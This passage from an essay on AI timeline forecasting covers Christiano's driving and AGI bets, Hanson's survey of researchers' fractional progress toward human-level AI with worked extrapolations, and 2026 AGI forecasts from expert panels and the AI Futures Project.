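He changed his mind about programming agents within months. He thinks they crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, according to The Decoder. Until then he had written about 80% of his code himself and left the rest to an agent, and that month the proportions reversed. In March 2026 he said he had probably not typed a line of code since December (Fortune, 2026). He still thinks agents need a person to provide direction, judgement and oversight, according to another article in The Decoder.

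His scepticism about agents was therefore wrong for his own programming, even though he had put serious software in the same class as driving. But his estimate for general AI runs to about 2035, and he gave no new date in his remarks about programming. Those remarks are also compatible with his march of nines, because an agent can do nearly all the typing at a level of reliability that would be far too low if nobody reviewed its work.

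Christiano lost his bets on driving but thinks they are only limited evidence about general AI. He accepts that the gap between "pretty good" and "good enough" is much larger than academic benchmarks suggest, and says he underestimated it. But driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance. Most minutes behind the wheel are easy, and the driver mainly has to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. A software engineer, by contrast, can run tests and think again before anyone uses the code. He also argues that in many jobs, exceptional moments matter more as opportunities than as occasions for mistakes.

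A reader of his account added that cars also limit the size of the AI model they carry. The reader roughly calculated that Tesla's driving computer used about 36 watts, and that one ten times as powerful would cut the car's range by about 6%. A data centre can run a much larger language model before power becomes a problem.

Christiano also compared how insiders in the two fields viewed his forecasts. People who worked on driverless cars had found his driving forecast too optimistic. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert, and the AGI researchers he most respected thought that was too low. This is a real difference, but he chose which researchers to respect, partly for their records over the previous ten years, when AI had advanced quickly. Their optimism may also resemble that of the car executives in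 2017. He said the record of driverless cars had lengthened his timelines for AI, though not enough to bring his estimate below 30%.

### Asking researchers how far they have come

Robin Hanson distrusts direct questions about when general AI will arrive. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that people use simple theories to think about distant, abstract events and neglect messy details. As evidence, he noted that survey respondents gave much later dates for when most people would lose their jobs than for when computers could do almost everything. He argued that researchers who have spent twenty years on one problem know which obstacles they haven't overcome.

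In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) asked experienced researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their own field had covered in the past twenty years. They had to judge the field as it was defined twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't pick out areas that later did well. He kept adding answers until 2017. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same rate, it will reach human-level ability in another 20/*f* − 20 years.

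| Progress in 20 years | Example | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Aaron Dollar on robotic grasping | over 1,980 |
| 5% | Melanie Mitchell on reasoning by analogy | 380 |
| 10% | Murray Shanahan on representing knowledge | 180 |
| 20% | Claire Cardie on processing language | 80 |

Hanson estimated that the areas he knew best had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability, and he concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. His forecast assumes that the last tenth takes as long as any other, so the wait would be longer if the last ten percent is hardest.

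AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies the same arithmetic to Hanson's sample and to its own 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers.

| Respondents | Median years to human level, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 24 |
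| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |

Veterans may have a better sense of the difficulties, but the same pattern would appear if most of the progress were recent, because the veterans' average includes the slow early years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their field was accelerating. Only eight respondents had at least 20 years' experience, so the 142-year figure is very uncertain.

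Acceleration greatly shortens the forecast. Suppose a field has come 5% of the way and its total progress doubles every ten years (an invented rate). It then needs log₂ 20, or about 4.3, more doublings, which take 43 years instead of the 380 given by a straight-line extrapolation. Some of Hanson's later respondents had noticed a change. In 2016 Henry Kautz reported that language processing had come only 10% of the way in twenty years but had accelerated noticeably in the last five. A straight-line extrapolation from his 10% leaves out that acceleration.

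The method also assumes that researchers know how far away human-level ability is, and that each field has to get there by itself. Language models undermined the second assumption, because the same training improved them at translation, answering questions and simple analogies. At a constant rate of progress, Cardie's estimate of 20% would put human-level language processing in about 2093. Roughly ten years after she gave it, a critic of the method found it hard to name a language task on which models were still worse than people. The critic also gave a model ten string puzzles of the kind Mitchell had used to study analogy, and it got nine right. The test was informal, and Mitchell may have meant much more by human-level analogy, but the result makes it seem unlikely that the field still has nearly four centuries to go.

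Progress in robotic grasping fits Hanson's survey better. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that he expects the dexterity of robot hands in actual use to remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036. Hanson's forecast may have been too pessimistic about language but roughly right about hands. How wrong it is about general AI again depends on whether the definition includes physical work.

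In his 2019 interview, Hanson also said that general AI was very unlikely to arrive surprisingly early, because he expected it to require many small advances. If it depended on a single discovery that could come at any time, with an average wait of two centuries, the chance in any given year would be about 1 in 200. If it depended on thousands of small advances, the random delays would mostly cancel out, and the total time might vary by only 10% or so. Faster progress in language doesn't refute his view, because small advances can come quickly.

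### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The hardest occupation therefore determines the date, however early AI meets the standard in the others. If AI had a 95% chance of meeting the standard in each of 100 occupations by some year, and the chances were independent, it would have a 0.6% chance of meeting it in all of them. Real occupations have a lot in common, so the true figure would be much higher, but requiring AI to meet the standard in every occupation is still demanding.

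The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, if the failure rate is constant over the course of a task, agents would need 24 to 27 months to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of the same length, and another 13 to 15 months for each additional nine of reliability.

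A forecaster who reasons this way can accept that the last part is hard and still expect general AI soon. That forecast depends on the trend continuing and on untested tasks behaving like METR's, which are tidier than most jobs. Agents have also been less reliable than the constant-rate model predicts, so the last part could take longer than this calculation suggests.

Sceptics have made errors too. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. One of Brooks's readers recalled that in 2014 AI experts thought it would take at least ten years for a program to beat the best Go players. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano said in 2023 that his many predictions about AI over the previous seven years had missed about equally often in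 both directions.

The institute's finding doesn't show that 2050 is too late a date for AGI. An expert could underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about the date, if benchmarks don't cover the hardest part of the work. But the expert would need evidence about that part, because a general belief that progress will be slow has already led to wrong predictions about the parts we can measure.
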